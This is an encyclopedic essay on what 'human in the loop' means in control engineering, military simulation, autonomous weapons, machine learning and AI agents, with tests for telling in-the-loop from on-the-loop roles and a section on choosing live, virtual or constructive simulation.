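# Human-in-the-loop systems in simulation, machine learning and conversational AI

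## What a loop is and where the phrase comes from

A human-in-the-loop system needs a person's contribution to produce its result. Examples include a flight simulator, which provides no training until a pilot sits at the controls, and a missile launcher that fires only on a soldier's command. Developers of machine-learning software use the phrase for the people who label the examples from which a program learns, and companies use it for chatbots that pass upset customers to staff. These arrangements have less in common than the shared name suggests. The phrase started in control engineering, where engineers could draw the loop, and it lost a different part of its meaning in each field that borrowed it.

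### The feedback loop and the control path

A feedback loop is a process whose result returns to its starting point and affects what happens next. For example, a pilot flying by hand at 3,000 metres reads the altimeter, compares it with her target height, and eases the stick back if the aircraft is low. The aircraft climbs, the altimeter changes, and she reads it again. If she skips any of these steps, the height drifts. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, diagrams the general case. A display shows the operator (the person who controls or supervises a machine while it runs) the difference between a desired value and the machine's present response. The operator moves a control to reduce that difference, and the new response goes back to the display. The same diagram applies to a driver steering a car or a worker running a chemical process by hand.

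People close a loop somewhat differently from hardware. A conventional automatic controller responds to the current error. Smith (1967) pointed out in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a report for NASA on how pilots might help to steer rocket boosters, that a person compares the desired state with the state that will exist if nothing changes, then plans one or more actions to reach the desired state. Smith thought this ability to look ahead meant that people could replace some of the hardware but could not generally be replaced by it.

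The loop is different from the control path, which is the chain of steps from a system's input to an output or action that takes effect. In the aircraft, the control path runs one way, from the altimeter through the pilot's eyes, judgement and hand to the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The loop closes only because the aircraft's new height then appears on the altimeter.

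Many systems have a control path but no return path. A program scores a loan application, a clerk approves the score, and the applicant gets a letter, but information about how the loan turns out may never reach the program or the clerk. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that decision systems normally work this way. Information flows in from many places, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to flow back to each of them, so they consider "loop" a poor metaphor. They are right that these paths don't form a loop, but the clerk may still be a necessary step, and a diagram of the control path is more useful for deciding where to put a person.

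### Steering a machine and supervising one

Suppose the pilot now sets the autopilot to 3,000 metres and takes her hand off the stick. The autopilot reads the height, compares it with the setting and moves the elevator. She glances at the instruments from time to time and could take back the controls. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied such arrangements, which he called supervisory control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) deals with undersea vehicles that a person directs from a distance. In Sheridan's strict definition, quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a person programs a computer now and then and receives information from it continually, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" with the machinery.

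There are therefore two loops. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew a low-level loop between the computer and the process it controls, and a high-level loop that passes through the person and the computer. He gave the supervisor six jobs:

- plan the task;
- teach the computer what to do, by giving it commands;
- monitor the automatic execution;
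- discover when the computer has failed or finished;
- intervene in an emergency, take manual control or reprogram;
- learn from experience.

"In the loop" has a definite meaning only when the loop is specified. In the strict sense, a person is in the loop of a process when their contribution is a necessary step in it. A person is on the loop when the process would finish without them but they can stop or change it. For example, a pilot who holds the plane at 3,000 metres by hand is in the loop that maintains height, while a pilot who watches the autopilot do this is on that loop. The pilot using the autopilot is still in the higher-level loop that sets the height, because nobody else chooses it.

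People have generally moved from the first position to the second. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a reprinted history of the field, describes six stages in the development of telerobotics, the building of robots that carry out simple tasks on their own under a distant human supervisor. The stages run from an operator whose hands are on the task itself to one person supervising several processes, each with its own computer.

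This move has a drawback that Smith identified in 1967, when he considered two roles for a pilot on a booster. In the first, the pilot interrupts the automatic control and steers entirely by hand. Smith judged this marginal at best, because the pilot would have to keep the rocket stable about three axes at once while its behaviour changed during the flight. In the second, automatic control flies the booster and the pilot may interrupt, adjust or command it. This looks better except when something fails. A person who takes over needs time to adapt to the machine's behaviour, perhaps as long as 15 to 30 seconds by Smith's estimate, and a failing rocket may not allow that much time. He proposed that the pilot follow the flight actively throughout, even making the control movements in parallel with the automatic system. He added that since a pilot in that position must perform as though essential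 to the loop, the designers "may as well" make the pilot essential.

Human-factors researchers later called this problem "out-of-the-loop" performance. People who watch a machine do a task lose track of what state it is in, and so respond badly when they have to act. Wilson and colleagues, reading a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris, note that the loop there is mainly one of information. The operator has lost awareness of the machine's state as well as control of it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, is a separate problem. It can affect a reviewer (a person who checks a machine's output or proposed action) who has every relevant fact on the screen.

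### From gun turrets to simulators

Research on people as parts of control loops goes back to the Second World War, when, according to Bekey, psychologists and engineers worked on aiming tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns. Sheridan dates the first published models of the human operator, which used the same kinds of equations as models of machines, to 1944 in Britain and 1947 in the United States. McRuer and Krendel's *The Man-Machine System Concept* (1962) described a closed-loop control system made up of a machine and "an actively participating human operator".

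The phrase was in print by July 1967, when Smith's report "Man in the Loop" appeared as the tenth volume of a NASA series. Smith used it from the first page without defining it, so engineers probably knew it already. He also wrote that aircraft pilots had gone from keeping their planes stable by hand to managing automatic systems, while missiles had been developed with nobody in the loop and engineers were then removing automation from them so that people could take part.

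Smith's design method also shows how the phrase could pass from vehicles to simulators. He advised engineers to begin with an equation that stands in for the pilot, then replace it with a trained pilot in a mock cockpit while a computer calculates the rocket's response. The pilot's loop stays intact even though the rocket is simulated. Such tests became commonly known as "man-in-the-loop simulation", and *Managing Man-in-the-Loop Simulations* (Cox and Sizer, 1989) treats them as a kind of project with its own management problems.

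Nine years later the US Department of Defense (DoD, 1998) gave the phrase its most quoted definition in a glossary of modelling and simulation: "A model that requires human interaction." The department took the wording from an August 1995 glossary for Distributed Interactive Simulation, a scheme for linking simulators over a network. By then "man" had become "human". The 1998 glossary listed "interactive model" as a synonym and gave the human in the loop a central role in virtual simulation, in which real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator.

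This definition requires a person but not a loop, since no result has to return to the person. It also doesn't require any particular kind of action. A program that stops once, asks a user for a number and then runs to the end would meet the 1998 definition. Some of the department's other entries do describe a return. In an "in-basket" simulation, for instance, a participant deals with a crisis through a series of memos, and later memos report the results of earlier decisions.

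### In, on and out of the loop: weapons

The familiar three-part wording comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by how much a human takes part. Human-in-the-loop weapons select and attack targets only when a person orders them to. Human-on-the-loop weapons select and attack targets under the supervision of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both with no human input or interaction. The organisation presented this division as a common one, so the usage already existed.

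The Pentagon issued its own directive on autonomy in weapons in the same month, using different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its own terms to the Pentagon's. Its on-the-loop weapon was the Pentagon's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and its out-of-the-loop weapon was the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon system". The Pentagon's second term also covered supervised weapons, so readers could disagree about whether an "autonomous weapon" had a human supervising it.

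For weapons, the loop is the process of choosing and attacking a target. A human must still give a command before anything happens, but does not have to steer. An operator who flies a drone by remote control is in the loop, and so is an officer who presses "yes" when a robot proposes a target it has found for itself. The officer is at a gate, a point where the process waits until a person acts. An operator on the loop has only a veto window, a limited time to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. The length of that window matters. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop.

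The three positions have since been applied in aerospace, where the phrase was already in use. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines a system as having a human in the loop if it takes no action without a human's approval. The paper considers this suitable for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, but prefers a person on the loop where human decisions may be too slow. In the 1960s, by contrast, the standard example of a human in the loop was a pilot correcting the stick from moment to moment.

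Some lawmakers have avoided the phrase. LIMSWiki's *Human-in-the-loop*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that a draft policy on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons in the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 used the words "human in the loop". The final text has "positive human actions" instead, which at least refers to something a person has to do.

### Machine learning and chatbots

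In machine learning, the phrase shifted from describing people who help run a system to people who help build one. *Society-in-the-Loop* describes paid workers labelling training data as a simple form of this, and adds that anyone who marks an email as spam is one of many humans in the loop of the spam filter. This use restores the feedback that the military glossary had dropped, since people correct the program's sorting and their corrections change how it sorts next time. Wilson and colleagues accept that this learning process is a real loop but object that it provides no oversight. Someone who labelled pictures for training cannot stop the system from giving a wrong answer later, and the systems that organisations deploy generally run on a model that has finished training.

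Later definitions combine the two senses. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) reviews ways to bring people into every step of the machine-learning life cycle. IEEE's undated reference page *Human In The Loop* applies the machine-learning sense to people who label or review during a model's training, evaluation or active operation. This definition counts a human contribution regardless of when it comes, and therefore regardless of whether it can prevent anything. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop further, to requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. That definition covers almost every system, since people write the requirements for all of them.

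Conversational AI is the latest field to adopt the phrase, and the hardest to date from a primary text. The usual description, as worded in LIMSWiki's copy, is that human-in-the-loop helps "to manage complex interactions that require human empathy", but the article cites no source for this. This description gives a reason for wanting a person but no longer requires the person to take part, since a chatbot may deal with most customers without any staff seeing the conversations. Opinions also differ on whether a person is needed. Wilson and colleagues quote a British government paper of 2023 that uses chatbots as the example of systems with "little need for human oversight or intervention". *Society-in-the-Loop* describes a different arrangement in crisis counselling, where a program classifies callers' messages and displays the results in real time to a counsellor, who does the talking.

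The current glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) covers all of this by saying that people "may" provide guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. The word "may" removes the necessity that was central to the 1998 definition.

### Four questions to ask of any system

Loose wording has practical consequences. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that cites a human presence to make a system look as good as possible. They note that European data-protection law attaches some rights to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation that can show any human involvement may owe the people affected less. The phrase "human in the loop" is clearer when the speaker specifies which loop or stretch of the control path they mean, which person is in it, what that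 person does there, and what happens if that person does nothing.

The fourth question best distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop, and the answers differ even among systems that share the name.

| System | Which loop or path | Which person | What they do | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown aircraft | Altimeter, stick, aircraft, altimeter | Pilot | Corrects the height continually | The height drifts |
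| Aircraft on autopilot | Setting a height and checking on it | Pilot | Chooses the height, watches, takes over | The aircraft holds the last height set |
| Flight simulator | Simulated aircraft and real trainee | Trainee | Flies | There is no training session |
| Weapon with a gate | Choosing and attacking a target | Soldier who gives the command | Says yes or no | The weapon does not fire |
| Weapon with a veto window | Choosing and attacking a target | Supervising operator | Can stop the attack | The weapon fires |
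| Spam filter | Learning from corrections | Any user who marks a message | Supplies a label | The filter goes on sorting but loses that correction |
| Chatbot with staff behind it | A customer's conversation | Member of staff | Takes over the conversation | The chatbot carries on, or the customer waits |

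## Telling whether a person is in the loop

Asking what happens if the person does nothing will settle most cases, as long as everyone has the same process and the same result in mind. The procedure is:

1. Name the process, including where it starts and ends.
2. Name the output, meaning whatever takes effect at the end.
3. Suppose the person does nothing, and ask whether any output would still appear.

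A person is in the loop if the system produces no output until they act. If it produces output without them but they can stop or change it, they are on the loop. If they cannot stop or change it, they are outside the process, however closely they watch it.

A bank might use a program to score loan applications and have an officer sign the letters. The officer is in the loop because the letters would pile up if officers stopped signing. "The officer" means whoever holds the job that day, since a colleague could sign instead. If the bank requires a signature only on approvals and sends refusals automatically, the officer is in the loop only for approvals, so the signature doesn't protect an applicant whom the program wrongly turns down.

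### Necessary and corrective contributions

Baum and Laux (2026) state the test more exactly in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human H is in the loop of a decision process P if and only if no run of P can effectively produce a decision without H's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. H is on the loop of P if and only if every default run of P produces a decision, but in some possible run H intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that decision or the process itself. They call the first kind of contribution "constitutive" and the second "corrective".

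The word "effectively" deals with mandatory sign-off. If a program drafts a decision unaided but the draft has no effect until an official endorses it, Baum and Laux count the official as in the loop, even if the official approves every file unread. Someone who could object to the draft but whose approval isn't required is on the loop.

A single decision can't show whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. When a clerk on the loop reverses a refusal, that approval depends on the clerk just as it would on a signing officer. The difference is that files the clerk leaves alone still go out.

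Some processes fit neither definition. Temporal, which makes software for long-running programs, publishes sample code for an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. The agent uses a language model to propose an action. If the action counts as risky, the agent waits, for days if necessary, for a person to approve it, and cancels it if the person refuses or a time limit passes. It takes other actions immediately. It is better to treat this agent as two processes, one for risky actions, with a person in the loop, and one for all other actions, without a person in the loop. The rule that classifies actions as risky therefore determines which ones a person reviews.

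The approval is a gate because the system cancels the action if nobody approves it within the time limit. If a programmer changed the code so that the action went ahead when time ran out, the same screen and button would give the person only a limited time to veto it.

### Approval and veto on the ten-level scale

That small change in the code corresponds to a step in the middle of the best-known scale of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the scale's ten levels, which go back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea vehicles.

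| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
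| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The computer acts |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The computer acts |

Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6, though it looks no bigger than any other on the scale, changes the kind of role the person has, because the process needs an approval but can go ahead without a veto. If the person is absent at level 5, work stops and somebody notices, whereas at level 6 every action goes through and the record looks the same as if an attentive person had agreed to each one. The role changes again from level 7 up, where nobody hears of an action until it has happened, so a person can at most influence later ones.

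A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a designer can automate each to a different degree. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale because it suggests that more automation must mean less human control. He prefers separate scales for automation and human control. A surgical robot can score high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make a more precise incision. He also quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

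### Correction during, after and in advance

People on the loop can intervene at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish correction during operation (synchronous), afterwards (asynchronous) and in advance (anticipatory). An operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard can correct them during operation by halting them. An auditor who reads last week's logs can change the settings that shape later decisions, but not the decisions already made. A manager can correct a program in advance by limiting what it may spend.

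Correction happens during operation, rather than afterwards, if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Baum and Laux therefore count reviewing a batch of decisions as correction during operation when the system releases the batch only after review. This classification fits if the batch goes out on schedule whether or not anyone has looked at it. If the batch waits for the reviewer, the review is a gate under their own rule on sign-off.

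People who correct a system afterwards also need a way for their corrections to reach it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. A chatbot helped 159 students with exercises, and the tutors read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week. Faas and colleagues class the tutors as on the loop, but the tutors' feedback reached the model only once, because the lecturer wanted to judge its quality before exposing students to its effects. The researchers redesigned the tutors' screens, and some changes made the work more interesting and sociable, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Apart from that one update, they could not change the system, so they were on the loop in name only.

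Correction in advance suits agents that take many small actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose the benefit of having an agent, and a periodic summary would be too coarse to protect her commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. Instead, she writes down rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. The revision is essential because Baum and Laux treat a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. Without that condition, every programmer would count as being on the loop of every program they had written.

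Some writers call this position "over the loop", but they don't use the term consistently. In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) complain that universities, governments and companies have not clearly defined such terms. According to Baum and colleagues, a human over the loop in Singh and Szajnfarber's scheme has power over the system's goals and constraints. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds reviewing overall performance and correcting problems afterwards, and warns that a person in this position learns late of harm to individuals.

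### Six cases

Baum and Laux limit their definitions to systems in operation, but the test works equally well for simulators and training pipelines. The table's last column shows how the answer depends on the process.

| Person | Process and output | If the person does nothing | Position | With a different process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee in a flight simulator | A training flight; the flight as flown | No training takes place | In the loop | Calculating the simulated weather: outside |
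| Analyst who only sets the inputs of a war game | One run of the game; its result | The run finishes | Outside | The whole study, from question to findings: in the loop |
| Annotator answering a model's queries | One round of training; an updated model | The round waits | In the loop | The finished model's answers to users: outside |
| Loan officer who must sign | Application to letter; the letter | No letter goes out | In the loop | Application to score: outside |
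| Clerk who may override | Benefit claim to payment; the payment | The program's decision stands | On the loop | An appeal that only the clerk can decide: in the loop |
| Supervisor of chats that run by themselves | Customer's question to reply; the reply | The chatbot replies | On the loop | A conversation the supervisor has taken over: in the loop |

People are most likely to disagree about the analyst. She chooses the forces and the terrain, and the computer then plays both sides to the end. She is in the loop of the study, because nothing would happen unless she started the simulation. During a run, however, she is not even on the loop unless she can halt or alter the run.

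In active learning, the model selects the examples whose labels it is least certain of, and the annotator labels them. Whether a chat supervisor can intervene in time depends on what counts as the output. If it is a single reply, the customer may have read it before the supervisor can object, so the correction comes afterwards. If it is the result of the whole conversation, the supervisor may still have time to change it.

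### Drawing the process wider or narrower

Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show how one person can hold several positions at once. The car waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lane, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks a route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct at the time, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity corrects it in advance.

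Combining positions makes oversight harder, because a person who helps to produce a decision is less able to judge it from a distance. This combination is also becoming more common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents which ask their users for approval turn those users into overseers as well. Where one person must do both jobs, Baum and Laux suggest that someone elsewhere in the organisation review the overall pattern of decisions, or that the system show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

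The choice of where a process starts and ends can also mislead. If the boundary is wide enough, somebody is always in the loop, because somebody switched the system on. The life-cycle definition in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* is wider still, adding "organization-in-the-loop", "ecosystem-in-the-loop" and "society-in-the-loop". These are reasonable concerns, but no test could show that a system lacks them. A boundary that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even if a person is involved later. For most purposes, the process should start when a case arrives and end where the result affects someone.

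### Whether the judgement is the person's own

A person whose approval is required can still add nothing if they only repeat the machine's output. Baum and Laux therefore also ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. If so, they call the intelligence "complementary", as when a judge who sees a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending can also weigh the law and the facts of the case. They call it "hybrid" when the judgement could not have the same content without the machine, as when a surgeon sees the boundaries of a tumour only through a computer-generated overlay.

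This question is separate from whether the person is in or on the loop. The judge and the surgeon are both in the loop. A warehouse operator and a hospital doctor may both be on the loop, but the operator may judge the robots' work independently, while the doctor, after long use of an early-warning system, may have come to judge danger by the same signs the system uses. The doctor can override an alert and still be relying on those signs. The doctor is then a weaker check, because doctor and system may miss the same patient.

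The words "in principle" make this test easy to pass. A judge who could reason independently but copies the score every time would still count as complementary. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments changed people's decisions and sometimes made them worse or less fair, even though the people had the final say. An organisation therefore also needs to know what its reviewers do in practice.

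General-purpose AI makes independence harder to preserve. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, contrasts narrow tools, which produce a score for an officer to weigh against the wider circumstances, with general-purpose systems, which can do the officer's analysis themselves. The paper calls human-in-the-loop review of many such tasks "conceptually incoherent" because the promised savings come only from relaxing the review. This objection is serious where a proper check would mean doing the analysis again, but it goes too far for work that is quicker to check than to do, such as finding a quotation in a long file.

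### The "humanwashing" objection

Wilson and colleagues would stop using the phrase for decision systems. Besides the missing return path, they object that it mixes two kinds of loop. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" gives you information and doesn't normally expect you to act. Someone in a control loop normally makes decisions that change what the machine does. People who hear that a system has a human in the loop may assume the human has control when the human only receives information. Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition, which asks for human input "at some level", and call it practically meaningless.

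Wilson and colleagues also think that the phrase reassures people without evidence. They cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse on decisions and better on creative tasks. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, but the combination did better when it was not. A combination can outperform the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone, so the review's standard is demanding, but its results do undermine the assumption that adding a person makes decisions better. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

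The causal test answers the complaint about vagueness well, and it works whether or not there is a loop. Baum and Laux say that the spatial metaphor "obscures more than it reveals", and they keep the familiar terms but give them a causal meaning.

The test doesn't answer the complaint about reassurance, because a person who approves everything still passes it. Baum and Laux accept this. They reserve "human oversight" for someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They treat that as a role on the loop, including where European law requires effective oversight. A person in the loop guarantees only that the process can stop, so it takes evidence to show that it stops at the right moments. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the system is learning or making decisions and, if it is making decisions, what effect the person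 has and whether anyone has shown it. They call the phrase "human in the loop" humanwashing when the person has no evident effect.

Their claim that decision systems contain no loops is too broad. Coding agents work in repeated cycles, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of a public collection of such loops, mostly before destructive or financial actions, or actions affecting live or outside systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight itself as a loop, in which overseers monitor a system, compare the risks with their goals, intervene and then see the effects. An organisation can build this kind of loop around a decision process that has none of its own. The tutors' experience shows what is missing when no one builds one.

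### AI in the loop of human work

Others prefer to speak of AI in the loop. Shneiderman objected that "human in the loop" puts people at the edge of the machine's work. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) follows him in placing AI in the loop as a supporting part under human direction. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) base the distinction on who makes the decision. They call a video recommender that people correct human-in-the-loop, because the program still chooses what to show. If a doctor prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain and a program suggests that she reconsider, they call this AI-in-the-loop because the doctor decides.

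The do-nothing test gives different labels. The video program keeps recommending without corrections, so the people are on the loop. If the doctor's program does nothing, she still writes the prescription, so the program is on the loop of her work. Natarajan and colleagues make nearly the same point when they say the doctor's system would exist without the AI.

Their distinction is still useful, because the causal test doesn't show who has authority. A loan officer who signs whatever the program recommends is a necessary step but decides very little. The distinction also affects how to judge success. Natarajan and colleagues would measure an automated system mainly by its accuracy, and a tool that helps a doctor by its effect on patients' health, including a comparison with and without the tool. Who has authority can vary within one job. They would automate the search for dangerous drug combinations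 and leave general diagnosis to a doctor with AI support.

Wilson and colleagues reject the reversed phrase too, because it keeps the loop and still reduces many different arrangements to one. The reversed phrase has also made the vocabulary less settled. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes a planning tool built on the AI-in-the-loop model and says that in a human-in-the-loop system the AI works by itself and escalates only exceptions. *Metis AI* (2026) describes work that a person does with AI support as both "constitutive" and "human-in-the-lead", and uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who reviews what the AI has produced. Baum and Laux, by contrast, call a reviewer constitutive if the reviewer's approval is mandatory.

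## Choosing between live, virtual and constructive simulation

The designers of a simulation decide whether a person is in the loop by choosing which parts are real. In the 1998 glossary that defined the human in the loop, the Department of Defense also classified simulations by whether the people are real or simulated and whether the equipment is real or simulated. Military trainers and testers still use this classification.

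### What the person does in each kind

In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, as when two pilots fly real jets in a mock fight. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. This can exercise motor control (as in a flight simulator), decisions such as when to commit weapons, or communication within a command team. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment. Real people supply inputs but "are not involved in determining the outcomes". For example, an officer may order a simulated battalion to take a hill, and the program calculates its speed, hits and losses.

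*Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) traces the scheme to a 1991 paper by the American general Paul Gorman, who thought the army should ideally use all three kinds of simulation together.

The department called the scheme "problematic". Human participation and the realism of the equipment can both vary to any degree, so no clear line separates the kinds. The T-7A Red Hawk, the US Air Force's new training jet, falls between two of them. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force officially accepts T-7A Ground Based Training System delivery*, students can practise with simulated sensors and weapons on their displays. A student who does this in flight is a real person in a real aircraft using a simulated radar.

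The boundary of constructive simulation is also unclear. If the officer sees her battalion stall and sends reinforcements, her decision changes the result, even though the program calculates every loss. The department's definition fits best when people set the inputs once and let the program finish. If they keep giving orders, they are in the loop when the program waits for them and on the loop when it doesn't.

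The department's last reservation was that the scheme has no category for simulated people working real equipment, such as "smart vehicles". A two-by-two table of people and equipment, each either real or simulated, shows the gap.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Real equipment | Live: crews flying real aircraft in the US military's annual Black Flag exercise | No official name: a driverless car on a test track |
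| Simulated equipment | Virtual: F-35 pilots in the US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment, which has cockpits inside domed screens | Constructive: computer re-runs of the 2025 Washington air collision with a newer warning system |

Holland and colleagues note that some people call the fourth cell "autonomy", and they argue that modern AI now fills it. Their example is a contest in which an AI program defeated an experienced F-16 pilot, but this contest belongs in the bottom row because the program flew a simulated F-16 and the pilot sat in a virtual-reality simulator. A car that drives itself around a real track is a better example.

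They favour a larger table, proposed by Loper and Sitterle in 2023, that also records whether AI capable of learning takes part. The table has no category for "simulated AI", because running the actual program is more practical than modelling a cruder version. The distinction is useful because software can have two roles in an exercise. A program that plays an enemy pilot stands in for a person, perhaps poorly, while one that will fly beside the pilot in service is the actual system, provided the exercise uses the same version.

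### Five questions

The choice depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What does the simulation have to achieve? Training needs the trainee, so it has to be live or virtual. A design test, such as whether crews can read a new display, usually starts in a simulator. A forecast of how often something will happen across many situations needs a constructive simulation.
2. Is human behaviour the thing under study? If so, a constructive simulation can't settle the matter, because its simulated people do only what their model makes them do.
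3. How many runs does the answer need? People can complete hundreds or thousands of runs, but not billions.
4. What does a run cost? An hour's flying in an F-35A costs $47,000, a Congressional Budget Office figure quoted in OKDiario's *Volar junto a cazas reales sin despegar del suelo* (2026). Pilots in the Joint Simulation Environment can fly more sorties in a week than they could in a year on open-air ranges, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics*.
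5. What would a mistake do? If it could kill someone or destroy an aircraft, the equipment should be simulated, at least at first.

The criteria for choosing a kind of simulation often conflict. A question about human behaviour may need more runs than people can fly, or a dangerous manoeuvre may also depend on physical strain that no simulator reproduces. The usual solution is to use more than one kind of simulation in sequence. In March 2026, members of five US services tested tactics in linked simulators at an exercise called Virtual Black Flag. *The limit does not exist* (2026), from the US military's news service, DVIDS, reports that crews were due to validate the same tactics in live flight in September. They also started in simulators so that they could practise jamming and electronic attacks without revealing them to an adversary.

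### Why a run with a person cannot be repeated

A constructive simulation gives the same result each time if it starts from the same inputs and uses the same sequence of random numbers. An analyst can therefore change one thing, run it again and attribute any difference in the result to that change. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made this kind of comparison after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. The airliner's crew had received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports that a newer warning system gave the alert eight seconds earlier when investigators simulated the same circumstances.

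Nobody could make such a clean comparison with a crew. A pilot who has flown the scenario once knows that a helicopter is coming and will look for it the second time. She may also be more tired or move the stick slightly differently, and since each movement changes what she sees next, small differences grow. Replaying a recording of her control movements doesn't help, because the recorded movements would stay the same even if the alert came earlier.

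Researchers therefore need many pilots and many encounters to separate the effect of a warning from the differences between people, and they can never be sure what a particular pilot would have done under the other condition. But they see people do things that no programmer thought of, and they learn how widely responses vary, which matters because a warning that works for the average pilot may still fail for a slow one.

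The purpose of training is to change the person being trained. The commander of an F-35 squadron at Misawa in Japan valued simulators for this reason during the Valiant Shield exercise of June 2026. In EIN Presswire's *13th Fighter Squadron integrates FENIX simulators into Valiant Shield 26* (2026), he explains that his pilots could face as many opponents as they needed, with no limit on fuel or weapons, then reset the scenario and fly it again.

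Tests of software that learns between runs are as hard to repeat as tests with a person. Testers who need exact comparisons have to freeze the version they are testing and control its random choices.

### One warning tested in all three kinds

A simulation might test whether a new cockpit warning helps crews avoid collisions. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which first alerts the crew to nearby traffic and then, if a collision seems likely, issues an instruction to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers tested TCAS's successor, ACAS X.

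The developers used constructive simulation first. They had a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, fitted to nine months of US radar tracks. They could draw random encounters from this model, simulate each with and without the warning system, and count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In earlier simulations, TCAS cut the estimated risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft had it, and about 62 if both had it and followed its instructions.

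These estimates need an enormous number of runs because near collisions are rare. If each encounter has a probability *p* of a near collision and the program simulates *N* encounters, the typical relative error is about 1/√(*Np*). With *p* at one in a billion, an error of 10% requires about 100 near collisions and therefore 100 billion encounters. Developers reduce this number by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and correcting the result for the bias. Even the smallest useful sample, a billion encounters, would take pilots in one simulator about 90,000 years at 30 encounters a day.

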